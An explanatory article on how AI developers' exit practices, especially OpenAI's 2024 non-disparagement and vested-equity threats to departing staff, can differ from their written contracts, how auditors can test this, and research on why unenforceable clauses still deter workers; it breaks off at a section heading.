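# How AI developers' exit practices can differ from their contracts, and how an auditor can check

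## What happens when someone leaves an AI developer, and what does a contract review see?

Staff at AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind can learn of safety problems in the large AI systems these companies train before anyone outside does. Whether a leaver (anyone who has resigned or been dismissed) feels free to talk depends partly on the contracts they signed. It also depends on offboarding, which is everything the company does with them from the notice of departure to the last document or payment. An auditor who reads only the contracts may think leavers are more or less free to talk than they are.

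This section follows the departure of Ruth, an invented safety researcher at an invented private developer. Her seven-day deadline, the email about her equity and the secrecy clause are based on what former OpenAI staff showed the American news site Vox in 2024. The rest of her story is made up.

### The papers Ruth signs on the way in

Ruth joined three years ago and signed three documents in her first week. The offer letter set her job title, salary and the number of equity units she would receive, which work much like shares. In the confidentiality agreement, she promised not to disclose trade secrets, unpublished research or internal documents, either during the job or after it. Such agreements are common in Silicon Valley, and it didn't worry her.

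The equity plan, which sets the rules for her units, was longer. She read the page with the schedule, under which she would earn her 4,000 units at 1,000 a year. The units she has earned are her vested equity, and the rest go back to the company when she leaves, which is normal. She skimmed a line near the end that required a leaver to sign "a general release" within 60 days of leaving or lose the vested units too. The release itself was not attached, but lawyers use "general release" for a promise not to sue over past events, so it looked like a formality.

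That line matters because it affects so much of her pay. Piper (2024) pointed out in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that equity can be worth far more than salary at start-ups like OpenAI. Staff tend to assume that the company can't take back vested units, just as it can't take back last year's wages.

But Ruth can't spend units, and because her employer is private, she can't sell them on the stock market as she could Google shares. She has to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which holders of a private company's equity may sell it. OpenAI told its staff in 2024 that it would try to hold one roughly every year, CNBC (2024) reported. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) cites an estimate that early employees and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic had sold about $14 billion of shares privately in five years, with OpenAI's employees receiving more than $9 billion over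 at least eight sales. In August 2026, OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*.

The company also sets the rules on who may sell shares. OpenAI's $6.6 billion sale in October 2025 was open only to people who had held their shares for more than two years, according to the news site Newsio (2025). Earlier OpenAI offers had made it harder for former employees to take part and had penalised those who went to competitors (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI stopped excluding people at competitors in June 2024, but current staff still had priority if holders wanted to sell more shares than investors had agreed to buy, according to a CNBC report carried by Newsio (2024).

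Suppose buyers at the last tender offer paid $400 a unit, which makes Ruth's 3,000 vested units worth $1.2 million on paper. If the company cancels them, she loses all of it. If the company instead shuts her out of tender offers, she keeps the units but can't turn them into cash, possibly for years. She may even have to pay tax on them in the meantime, since staff at private companies can owe tax on stock before they are able to sell it, as Wilson noted. A stock-market listing would greatly weaken a threat to exclude her, because she could then sell to anyone, but it wouldn't affect a power to cancel her units.

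### From resignation to six months afterwards

Ruth gives two weeks' notice, and human resources invites her to a half-hour exit meeting by video. The representative follows a script that covers returning her laptop, continuing her health insurance, and remembering the confidentiality agreement. When Ruth asks about her units, the representative says she'll keep them once the paperwork is done. Ruth is the only person who writes down this answer.

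On her last day, an employee receives an email with a link to a separation agreement, the contract a company offers at departure. The agreement, titled "General Release", contains the promise not to sue that she expected, followed by several pages of terms she did not expect. One is a non-disparagement clause, an indefinite promise not to criticise the company. Another requires her to keep the agreement secret, including its existence. The link expires in seven days.

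Ruth writes back to ask for two more weeks so that a lawyer can review the agreement. Human resources refuses and adds that failing to sign could affect her equity. She signs on the sixth day. She then receives her last payslip, a countersigned copy of the agreement and a statement showing 3,000 vested units.

An ordinary severance deal has many of the same clauses, which is one reason outsiders can see nothing unusual in a document like Ruth's. Employers often ask for non-disparagement and for secrecy about the terms, because disputes with former staff are expensive and because they don't want every later leaver to demand the same payment. But a leaver who refuses an ordinary deal gives up only a few weeks' or months' extra salary that they have not earned, so someone who would rather keep the right to speak can turn the money down and be no worse off than before. Ruth would be turning down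 three years of pay she had already worked for.

In the fourth month the company holds a tender offer and Ruth sells some of her units. In the fifth she tells a podcast host that managers cut short a safety test she was running. In the sixth a law firm sends her a demand letter, asking her to have the episode taken down, quoting the non-disparagement clause and reserving the company's right to sue. She asks the host to remove the episode, and the company never goes to court.

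### Four pressures and where each leaves a trace

The company's handling of Ruth's exit gave her four reasons to keep quiet. Any of them may be missing from the template, the blank standard agreement the company keeps on file.

- She had a short signing deadline, seven days for a contract on which $1.2 million depended. If the template has no deadline in it, the trace lies in the covering email, the expiry date on the signing link and the replies to people who asked for longer.
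- She received warnings about her equity, one spoken and one by email. If the template has no such warning, the trace lies in the representative's sent mail, the script for the exit meeting and the notes that leavers made at the time.
- She had to keep the agreement secret. If the template has no secrecy clause, the trace lies in the versions that particular leavers signed, or in what human resources told them in the meeting.
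- She got a demand letter. Lawyers write these after the event, for one person, so the trace lies in the files of the legal department and its outside law firm, and in the leaver's own post.

The spoken warning is the hardest of these to recover. If Ruth had not taken notes and the representative had improvised, the only record of it would be their memories.

### What a reviewer can conclude from the documents

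Contract review is the audit step in which the auditor reads the wording of agreements and policies. Suppose an auditor asks Ruth's former employer for the current templates of all four documents. The separation template contains the release, the non-disparagement clause and the secrecy clause, with a blank for human resources to fill in the signing date. It has nothing about equity.

An auditor can establish from the documents what a person who signs has promised, for how long, whether there is an exception for reports to regulators, and what powers the company has kept for itself. Comparing the documents can also reveal a serious problem. For example, the equity plan may vaguely require "a general release", and the document of that name may contain a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Together, they make vested equity depend on not criticising the company. Neither document shows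 this alone, so an auditor who asked only for the separation template would miss it.

A contract review can't show how the company used the documents. The template leaves the number of days blank, so the auditor can't tell how many anyone got. The auditor also can't tell whether Ruth signed this version or an older one, whether some leavers negotiated the clause away, or what the representative told them when they asked about their units. A template with no non-disparagement clause would have the same limit, because a representative could still tell a leaver that people who talk tend not to get into tender offers.

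Financial auditors have long dealt with this kind of problem. They call any rule or procedure meant to prevent an error a control, and they ask separately whether it is well designed and whether it works in operation. Suppose a café owner tells staff to check the fridge temperature every morning and evening and initial a chart on the door. The rule is well designed, since anyone who follows it will notice a broken fridge within half a day. But if an inspector looks at the chart on Friday afternoon and finds Saturday and Sunday already initialled, staff are not following the rule.

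American auditors of listed companies apply the distinction between design and operation under *AS 2201*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard on controls over financial reporting. A control passes on design if it would achieve its purpose when competent people with the right authority operate it as prescribed. It passes on operation if it is running as designed and the person operating it has that competence and authority. The standard ranks the ways of testing a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From least to most, they are asking people, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective.

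The PCAOB wrote this for accounts, but most of it applies to departures by analogy. Suppose Ruth's employer has a policy that gives every leaver at least three weeks to consider an agreement and bars human resources from mentioning equity as a reason to sign. An auditor who reads the policy will find a decent design. But Ruth's seven-day link and the email about her units are evidence that the policy isn't operating as designed. Reading the policy isn't even a full test of its design, because the PCAOB expects that test to combine questions, observation and documents.

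The top rung of the ladder is mostly out of reach, because an auditor can't resign from the company to see what happens. The nearest substitute is a walkthrough, in which auditors follow one transaction from its origin through the company's systems, using the same documents and software as the staff, and question the people who handle it at each step. An auditor could follow Ruth's departure in the same way, starting with her resignation email, continuing through the meeting, the link and the refusal, and ending with the law firm's letter.

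How much such a file proves depends on the conclusion the auditor wants to draw. Under PCAOB guidance, an auditor generally needs less evidence to conclude that a control is not working than to conclude that it is. Ruth's email is enough to show that human resources broke the policy once, whereas a clean file for another leaver shows only that they followed it with that person. But the PCAOB also accepts that a control can be effective overall despite an occasional lapse, so the auditor would need to check more leavers to find out whether the company breaks the policy regularly.

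### The gap in the other direction

In Ruth's story, practice is harsher than the text, but it can also be more lenient. A template may have a seven-day limit that human resources extends for anyone who asks. A company may also say it will not use a power before it deletes the wording that grants it. In June 2024, according to the CNBC report in Newsio, OpenAI told staff that it would not enforce provisions in its equity documents that forced leavers to give up their units at fair market value, and that it would revise the documents to match. Until the revision, anyone who relied on the documents would have misunderstood the company's current stated policy.

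Google DeepMind is a current but contested example. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported in November 2026 that staff were challenging a lifelong non-disparagement clause. Google says that it does not apply the restriction to former employees, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). A contract review would accurately record the lifelong ban, but it could not confirm or refute Google's account. To do that, an auditor would need to hear from some former employees.

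## What did OpenAI's departures show that its contract templates did not?

The real departures behind Ruth's story became news on 17 May 2024, when Piper reported that people leaving OpenAI had to promise never to criticise it or risk losing equity they had already earned. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team working on controlling AI systems smarter than people, had resigned that week, and Leike at first said only "I resigned." Piper had seen the agreement that kept other former staff quiet. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit because he doubted that OpenAI would behave responsibly, had confirmed publicly that he gave up what was probably a huge sum to avoid signing it.

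Five days later Vox published Piper's second report, which drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, including the standard exit papers and emails between the company and departing employees. Anyone who had read the full set of standard papers would have found the threat to equity, but the emails also showed how the company behaved when an employee hesitated.

### The equity threat was in the signed papers

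OpenAI's staff held their equity as units in Aestas, a holding company. The *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) gives departing staff 60 days to deliver a general release of claims. Those who miss the deadline lose all their units, including vested ones, effective the day they left. They must also repay any distributions they should not have received as a result.

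Like Ruth, a new employee who read that far could have taken the release for a formality. But it has to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", and OpenAI evidently took this wording as permission to add other promises. The contract exempts a few of the departing employee's rights from the release, such as the right to have the company cover certain legal costs, but not the right to criticise OpenAI.

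The exit papers that OpenAI (2024) sent to a leaver that year consist of a short letter and a General Release. The letter confirms the resignation, asks for the laptop back and repeats the 60-day condition. The release has 25 numbered clauses, and the ones that bear on speech are easy to pick out:

- Clause 1 sets out what the leaver gets for signing, which is the units that have already vested. There is no severance pay.
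- Clause 10 binds the leaver to keep the terms confidential "now and forever". They may tell a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family, but they are liable if any of those people talks.
- Clause 11 entitles OpenAI to recover the units, plus its legal fees, if it establishes that the leaver broke the agreement.
- Clause 14 bars "disparaging" or "derogatory" statements made in a way "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". It has no end date, and it protects the company's officers, directors and investors as well as the company.
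- Clause 24 makes the whole agreement void unless the leaver signs within seven days.

Clause 11 meant that departing employees could lose their equity whether or not they signed. Those who refused could lose it after 60 days, and those who signed could lose it years later for giving a frank interview.

The seven-day limit was also in the text, whereas the template in Ruth's case left the number of days blank. Anyone who read the letter and the release together would have noticed that the letter gave a leaver 60 days to sign a release, but the release expired after seven. On the eighth day, a leaver who had not signed would have needed a new release and had 52 days left to get one, but neither document required OpenAI to send it.

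The published secrecy clause is a little milder than the reporting. Piper wrote that even acknowledging the agreement would break it, whereas clause 10 covers its terms and the settlement amount and does not mention its existence. The wording may have varied, since Vox later published three versions of the exit documents. It's also hard to see how anyone could discuss having signed the agreement without revealing some of its terms, so a cautious departing employee would probably have treated the two rules as the same.

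Two further clauses would have misled a reviewer who worked from signed copies. Every signed copy of this form would contain the leaver's own declaration, in clause 9, that they signed voluntarily, "without any duress or undue influence", and that they either had a lawyer or chose not to have one. In clause 16 the leaver also declares that they did not rely on anything the company's representatives told them outside the written agreement.

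### What only the correspondence showed

Vox reviewed two cases in which the exit papers expired after seven days. In spring 2024, one departing employee asked for another week to review them, and a company representative replied by email that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". Another asked for two more weeks. The company replied that not signing "could impact your equity", that this was true for everyone, and that it was "just doing things by the book".

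Vox asked four specialists in employment and labour law about that last remark. One of them, the California attorney Chambord Benton-Hayes, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

The people who wrote to human resources wanted time to find legal advice. If they signed on the seventh day without it, clause 9 of their signed copy would record that they had "elected not to retain legal counsel". A reviewer who had the signed copy but not these emails would think they could have had a lawyer and chose not to.

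According to Vox, most departing employees gave in and signed. One took legal advice instead of signing the first agreement, and then received a second set of papers. In these, OpenAI no longer warned that it could cancel his units, but threatened that he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" if he did not sign. He described what he faced on leaving as a "legal retaliation toolbox".

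The new threat was to shut him out of tender offers, which would be nearly as bad for him as losing the units. OpenAI could shut a leaver out of every sale and still truthfully state that it had never taken anyone's vested equity. The Aestas agreement had always allowed this, because Section 7.9 lets the manager, an OpenAI company, decide who may buy and sell in a tender offer, how much they may sell and at what price.

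A thorough reviewer of the standard papers could have known that OpenAI could exclude people from sales, but not that someone at the company invoked this power after a departing employee got a lawyer. That is clear only from comparing his two sets of papers. Vox could not establish who had authorised the change.

It is harder to judge how often this happened. The documented cases are two seven-day deadlines, two emails about extra time and one changed threat, and some may concern the same people. The representative's remark that the warning was true for everyone is good evidence of a general rule, because it comes from the company, which had no reason to overstate it. It's weaker evidence that every leaver who asked for time got the same reply. At least one leaver clearly went past the seven days, since OpenAI sent him new papers after he had turned down the old ones.

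Former OpenAI employees who were able to sell their units faced terms that no contract mentioned. *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (CNBC, June 2024) describes an internal document on past tender offers. OpenAI had held three rounds by then, and former employees typically sold months after current ones. In at least two rounds, former employees could sell at most $2 million of units each, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. Former employees who had joined competitors could not take part in the official tender and sold through separate private deals.

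OpenAI said it separated former from current staff to avoid delaying sales for current staff. It said it separated competitors' employees because the law requires a seller in a tender to receive certain information, which had included unannounced details of its Microsoft deals. The reason about competitors seems fair, but it doesn't explain the $2 million limit for a leaver who had gone to a university or retired.

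Lawyers disagreed about the sale rules. Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that private companies generally keep a lot of discretion over resales and that OpenAI was "far from the only company to act like this". Another lawyer, who asked not to be named, called the treatment of people who joined competitors "undue pressure".

The table shows which of these pressures a contract review would have caught. "Templates" here means all the standard papers, including the holding-company agreement, which an auditor would not receive by asking only for exit documents.

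| Pressure on the leaver | Where it came to light | Would a reader of the templates have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of vested units without a signed release in 60 days | Separation letter and holding-company agreement | Yes |
| Promise never to criticise the company | General Release | Yes, but not in the joining paperwork, which mentions only a general release |
| Loss of units for speaking out after signing | General Release | Yes |
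| Secrecy about the terms | General Release | Yes |
| Seven days to sign | General Release and emails | Yes |
| Refusal of extra time | Emails | No |
| Equity warning in reply to a request for extra time | Email | No, although the threat itself was in the letter |
| Exclusion from tender offers for not signing | Later exit papers | The power, yes. The threat, only with the later version of the papers |
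| Switch to that threat after a leaver took legal advice | One leaver's account and his two sets of papers | No |
| Lower limits and later dates for selling | Internal document on tender offers | No |

### Who knew about the provision?

OpenAI first responded through a spokesperson, who told Piper after her 17 May report that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company understood this as a change of policy. When Piper asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

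Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised on social media the next day. He repeated that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity, wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", and conceded that the provision should not have been in any document or communication. He said he had not known about it and should have. In a message to staff that leaked to Vox, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote that the provision dated from 2019, that his team had caught it about a month earlier, and that the delay "is on me".

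The signatures make this account harder to accept. Altman had signed the Aestas agreement in three places on 10 April 2023. Kwon and Diane Yoon, then vice president of people, had signed the separation letter with the 60-day condition. The name of Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, appears on the General Release. When Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the holding-company papers without Altman's knowledge, Kwon responded by apologizing for the distress caused and promising to work harder on the problem.

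Altman's signature shows that he approved the agreement and is responsible for it, but not that he read it. The cancellation clause is on page 51, among rules on capital accounts and the taxation of transfers, and chief executives do sign long documents on their lawyers' advice. Kwon's position is more awkward because the letter he signed is short, is addressed to one departing employee at a time, and gives the condition on vested units its own paragraph.

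Kwon's "about a month" would put his team's discovery of the provision around the middle of April 2024, but it is unclear whether human resources kept warning leavers about their equity after that. Vox dated the refusal of an extra week only to "this spring." An auditor with access to the company's sent mail could quickly establish which came first. If the warnings continued after the discovery, the claim of ignorance would cover only the years before it.

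Nothing published contradicts the claim that nobody ever lost vested equity. Kokotajlo believed he had given up his units by not signing, and the wording of the Aestas agreement supported that belief. OpenAI maintained that it had not taken vested equity "even when people didn't sign the departure documents". That can be true if the company never applied the clause. In that case its practice was milder than its contract, and the leavers who signed gave up their right to speak to avoid a loss that OpenAI had not so far imposed on anyone. The unit balances of people who never signed would show whether OpenAI took any vested equity.

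### What OpenAI withdrew

In a fuller statement to Vox on 22 May, OpenAI said it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees from the clauses they had signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", that is, unless OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company wrote to former staff the next day, saying it would not cancel vested units whether or not they had signed, and releasing most past employees from the clause. Some former staff have since stated publicly what they signed, in *Non-disparagement canaries for OpenAI*.

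Later statements omitted the exception for mutual promises. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) quoted an OpenAI spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, saying in August that the company had voided the provisions "for all current and former employees back in May". Either OpenAI had also released the people with mutual clauses by then, or her statement was too broad. The company has not published how many leavers had a mutual clause, and these are likely to be the ones who negotiated individually, perhaps after a dispute. An auditor should first ask for a list of them.

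The threat of exclusion from tender offers remained after the threat of cancellation had ended. In late May a former employee wrote to OpenAI asking whether it would exclude people from sales "under any circumstances", and whether it might force them to sell their units back. The second question arose from section 7.8 of the Aestas agreement, which allows the company to buy out a leaver at any time for "Fair Market Value". This alarmed leavers because, on receiving their units, they were required to tell the US tax authorities that the grant's fair market value was $0, and they wondered whether OpenAI could now pay them that. The company told CNBC that it had never required a repurchase at $0. When CNBC's report appeared on 11 June, the former employee was still waiting for a reply, although OpenAI said that it was answering individual inquiries.

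OpenAI's public answers on sales changed slightly during these weeks. In May the company told Vox that former employees had been eligible to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". That did not address the case Vox had asked about, a leaver who would not sign. In June its statement to CNBC added "or what they signed at departure". Both statements were about price, so they could be accurate even though the limit on how much former staff could sell was one-fifth of everybody else's.

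OpenAI then reversed most of these policies. Around mid-June, it used its equity software to tell staff that "all sellers (current and former service providers) will have the same sales limit", according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). It also dropped the forced buyout and the exclusion of competitors' employees. It did not mention its donation rounds, in which staff could give vested units to charity for a tax advantage, and from which it could exclude former employees.

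The following month, five US senators led by Brian Schatz asked OpenAI for a wider commitment in a letter that set a deadline of 13 August (Senator Schatz's office, 2024). Among other things, they asked whether OpenAI would remove any other provision it could use to penalise staff who raised concerns, such as the power to block sales in tender offers. OpenAI replied within weeks that it had never cancelled vested equity, would not do so, and had updated its documents, but it did not address the sales. This is puzzling, since it had told its staff in June that it would treat former employees almost equally and could easily have repeated that.

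Later sales suggest that OpenAI kept its word to former employees. Fortune reported that the late 2024 tender offer ran under the looser rules, which may have allowed even the founders of Anthropic, a direct competitor, to sell OpenAI shares. Fortune (2025) reported that former employees were again among the sellers in a planned deal of about $6 billion in August 2025. Neither sale shows whether OpenAI excluded anyone for public statements. To check, an auditor would need lists of the former employees who asked to sell and those who did.

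### The complaint to the SEC

One or more OpenAI whistleblowers had meanwhile gone to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. In *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (Kohn, 2024), their lawyer described a formal complaint and a follow-up letter of 1 July 2024 to the SEC's chairman calling for an immediate investigation. He called the agreements "clear violations" of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law under which the SEC bars companies from impeding reports to it (Rule 21F-17). The letter became public that month, and ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, shared a copy with the Associated Press.

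The whistleblowers' lawyers alleged four violations:

- OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities.
- The agreements were themselves confidential, although they contained violations.
- Staff had to give up payments that Congress had intended as a reward for whistleblowers.

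The complaint also covered employment and severance agreements, so the lawyers may have relied on documents that Vox never published. Still, the General Release allows a rough check of each allegation. Clause 10 plainly requires secrecy. Clause 12 forbids disclosing proprietary information without the chief operating officer's written consent and makes no exception for regulators. Clause 14, on disparagement, has exceptions for labour-law rights and court orders but doesn't mention the SEC.

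OpenAI could reasonably answer the last two by pointing to clause 5, under which nothing in the release stops the leaver from "giving information to" any state or federal agency. A lawyer would read the other clauses in that light, but a leaver without one might well not, because the exception comes nine clauses before the promise it limits. The exception also didn't cover speaking to journalists or to colleagues still at the company.

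Clause 5 counts against OpenAI because it lets the leaver talk to an agency but waives "any monetary or other recovery" if the agency pursues a claim on their behalf. Clause 20 has a narrower waiver, limited to money from OpenAI. It is arguable whether either waiver covers an SEC reward. The SEC does pursue such terms. In May 2026 it fined the retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that let former staff take part in SEC investigations but barred them from receiving whistleblower money, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026).

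The lawyers wanted the SEC to act even if OpenAI had already fixed its contracts, and they pointed to an earlier case in which the agency had penalised a company that agreed to change its wording. More than two years later, the SEC has announced no action against OpenAI over the agreements. It doesn't normally disclose investigations that end without a case, so it may have investigated the complaint and dropped it, or never taken it up.

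### Grassley's questions

Grassley's staff spoke to OpenAI's on 19 and 29 July and asked for records. On 1 August he put three questions to Altman in writing, with a deadline of 15 August. Grassley (2024) wanted to know:

- whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions from its agreements, with copies of the new versions;
- how many requests it had received from employees since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, with records showing whether it had allowed each one;
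- how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023, with the basis and outcome of each.

Only the request for new versions concerns wording. The question about employees' requests for consent to go to the authorities is useful for auditors because it calls for a log of decisions about particular people. If OpenAI required that consent, it should have had requests and replies on file. An answer of zero would have been ambiguous, because it could mean that staff went to the authorities without asking or that nobody dared to ask.

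Grassley did not ask how long departing employees had been given to sign, how many had asked for more time, or who had received the threat about tender offers, though all of this had been public since May. OpenAI could have fully answered his question about wording by sending a template with no objectionable terms.

Grassley's spokesperson told reporters that OpenAI had not handed over the records when Grassley sent his letter. Bourgeois responded in the press that OpenAI's whistleblower policy protects the right of staff to raise issues with any government agency, and that the company had updated its documents. Altman added that it wanted current and former staff to "feel comfortable" raising concerns. No written reply to the three questions has become public, and Grassley's inquiry has not made the revised agreements public either. OpenAI may have answered him privately.

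### Markov's declaration and the Musk trial

The question of what Altman had known came up again in April 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI over its plan to become a more conventional for-profit company. Twelve former employees asked the court for permission to file a brief opposing the plan. Fortune (2025) reported that one of them, the researcher Todor Markov, attached a declaration calling Altman "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of the exit agreements.

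According to Futurism's summary of his account, Markov discovered the clause in 2024 while working at OpenAI. Altman told an all-hands meeting that he had not known about it. Vox then published the papers with Altman's signature. Markov concluded that Altman was probably also lying to staff about other important things, including the company's commitment to safe AI.

Markov is a useful witness to what Altman told the meeting. His declaration confirms that Altman gave employees the same denial he gave the public, and many others must be able to back it up or correct it. The declaration adds little on whether the denial was false, because on that point Markov relied on signatures that Vox had already published, which are open to both the innocent explanation and the damning one. When he made the declaration, he was working for Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. That is a reason for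 some caution about his view of Altman's character, but less so about his account of a meeting that hundreds of people could have attended.

The court never tested these claims or ruled on whether Markov was right. The judge refused the former employees permission to file their brief, on the ground that it contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions then before the court.

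Musk's case went to trial in spring 2026. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* describes his lawyer, Steven Molo, questioning Altman about whether he had a history of being "deceptive" in business. Musk's team spent much of its time on the board's brief removal of Altman in 2023. The exit agreements would have fitted that line of questioning, but it is unclear whether anyone raised them in front of the jury. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jurors took less than two hours to side with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk knew of the for-profit plans and sued too late. A verdict on those grounds does not settle the dispute from May 2024 over what Altman knew about the exit papers.

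## Why do deadlines and warnings work even when the threat could not be carried out?

Most people who left OpenAI signed the exit agreement, according to Vox, although the company says it never took vested equity from those who refused. Signing was understandable, because people who are leaving have to act on what they believe will happen, and they cannot know what the company intends or how a judge would rule.

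A threat can be empty because a court would refuse to enforce it or because the company would never carry it out. The person leaving doesn't know either of these things, so an empty threat feels much like a real one.

### What a 5% doubt costs

Suppose Hugh, another invented researcher, leaves a developer with $2 million of vested equity. Human resources tells him he could lose it unless he signs a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Hugh thinks the threat is probably a bluff and puts the chance of losing the equity at 5%.

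The expected cost of a risk is the loss multiplied by its probability, so for Hugh the expected cost of refusing is 0.05 × $2,000,000, or $100,000. If the company cannot or does not intend to take the units, the true figure is zero. But Hugh has only his own estimate, so he signs unless he thinks the freedom to speak is worth more than $100,000.

Hugh would probably give up even more than $100,000 to avoid a one-in-twenty chance of losing $2 million, because most people would find that gamble worse than a certain loss of $100,000. Economists often model this by assuming that each doubling of someone's wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction. If Hugh has $200,000 in other savings, he has $2.2 million with the units and $0.2 million without them. On that assumption, the gamble is worth as much to him as having $1.951 million for certain (2.2^0.95 × 0.2^0.05, in millions), so he would give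 up about $249,000 to avoid a risk that may not exist.

A company risks very little by making the threat. American law does not typically penalise those who write unenforceable terms into contracts, according to *Deterring Unenforceable Terms*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*. *The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms* (Furth-Matzkin, 2019) points out that a court that objects to a term will usually strike it out and leave the rest of the contract in force. Regulators do fine companies over some exit clauses, as the SEC did with Foot Locker, but the worst outcome for the company is usually that it ends up where it would have been without the term.

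### How a short deadline protects a mistaken belief

Suppose an hour with a lawyer who knows equity plans, and calls to two former colleagues who never signed and kept their units, would lower Hugh's estimate from 5% to 0.5%. His expected cost of refusing would fall from $100,000 to $10,000. If he values the freedom to speak at $40,000, he would now refuse instead of signing.

The lawyer's first free appointment is in ten days. If Hugh has 21 days to decide, he keeps the appointment and refuses to sign, but if he has only seven, he signs before the appointment. The contract, the law and the company's intentions are the same in both cases.

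Asking for more time can make things worse for Hugh. If human resources replies that not signing could affect his equity, he learns that someone at the company is willing to put the threat in writing. If this raises his estimate of that risk to 10%, refusing now has an expected cost of $200,000. He can still see the lawyer in the second week, but by then he will have made the promise and would have to break it.

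Legal advice also corrects some beliefs better than others. A lawyer can tell Hugh whether a court would probably uphold the cancellation of vested units, but not whether the company will let him into the next tender offer, because the company may have complete discretion over that. Even with a month to take advice, his estimate of the risk of being excluded might barely change.

### Tenants who believed a void clause

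Furth-Matzkin ran three experiments on how people respond to unenforceable lease terms. In the first, 397 Massachusetts residents recruited online each read and signed one of three leases for an imaginary flat. One lease accepted the landlord's liability for damage caused by negligence, another denied it in a clause that is void in Massachusetts, and the third did not mention it. The participants then imagined that the landlord had known about a leaking roof for two months and done nothing, and that rain had ruined their television. A repair would cost $200.

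Only 2% of the people with the correct clause would have paid for the repair themselves without contacting the landlord, compared with 23% of those with the void clause and 16% of those with no clause. Many people with no clause therefore gave up simply because they didn't know the law. This suggests that deleting a bad clause from exit papers would help leavers less than replacing it with an accurate statement of their rights.

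The second experiment is the most relevant to deadlines because it measured whether people would check. Furth-Matzkin offered 105 participants a $2 bonus, which doubled their pay, for correctly working out whether the landlord had to pay for the television. They could search the web, and 91% of those whose lease had no clause did, compared with 57% of those whose lease had the void clause. People who had read the void clause apparently thought they already had the answer.

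Searching helped, but among participants with the void clause, only 52% of those who searched got the answer right, compared with 6% of those who didn't. Most searchers spent ten minutes or less. The percentages are imprecise because each lease had only about 35 participants, before dividing them by whether they searched. Participants also chose whether to search, and those who did may have already been more doubtful of the clause.

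The third experiment removed that problem by giving a random half of 405 participants a short, plain statement of the law. Among those with the void clause, 22% would have paid for the repair themselves without the statement, compared with 5% with it. The share who thought they would probably win in court was 25% without the statement and 74% with it. Furth-Matzkin warns that people absorb a simple statement in a survey more easily than legal information in real life. Tenants who know a clause is void may also give in to avoid a quarrel with the landlord.

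### Workers who turned down jobs they were free to take

A noncompete clause bars an employee from joining a competitor for some time after leaving. Some American states, including California, refuse to enforce these clauses against ordinary employees, but employers there still use them. Researchers can therefore compare people who signed similar clauses under different laws.

The largest comparison uses a 2014 survey of 11,505 American workers and job seekers. *Noncompete Agreements in the U.S. Labor Force* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) reports that about 18% had a current noncompete, and only 10% of employees negotiated over theirs. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (2020), by the same researchers, finds that people with noncompetes changed jobs less, and moved to competitors less often, whether or not their state enforced the clauses. In states that don't enforce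 them, workers still frequently gave the clause as an important reason for declining a competitor's offer.

An earlier version, *Noncompetes and Employee Mobility* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2018), found that employees who believed their employer would sue and a court would enforce the clause were nearly 60 percentage points more likely to turn down an offer because of the clause. The actual law in their state did not predict whether they saw the clause as a barrier.

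Once the analysis accounted for whether the employer had reminded the employee about the clause, the link between employees' beliefs and turning down an offer shrank sharply. A reminder was associated with a 39-point increase in the likelihood of turning an offer down. This is only a correlation, and employers may save reminders for people they are prepared to sue. But it fits the idea that a large part of what employees believe about a clause comes from the company's messages.

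Prescott and Starr (2024), in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, found that employees tend to believe that even clearly unenforceable noncompetes are enforceable, including their own. According to Daniel Barnhizer's 2023 review of a draft on Jotwell, a legal scholarship review site, about 75% of employees in states that enforce noncompetes correctly thought the clauses were enforceable there, while about 70% of employees in states that don't enforce them wrongly thought the same. Employees who made this mistake searched less for jobs at competitors, who might have corrected them.

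Employers seem to benefit when workers wrongly believe that an unenforceable clause binds them, and some may encourage that belief. Among employees with an offer from a competitor, employers reminded 71% of those with an unenforceable clause about it, compared with about a third of similar employees elsewhere. Prescott and Starr also tested what happens when workers learn the law. Barnhizer reports that learning the law may make workers more willing to look for other jobs, but cautions that other pressures can hold them back even when they know the clause is void.

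### The reminder that halved job moves

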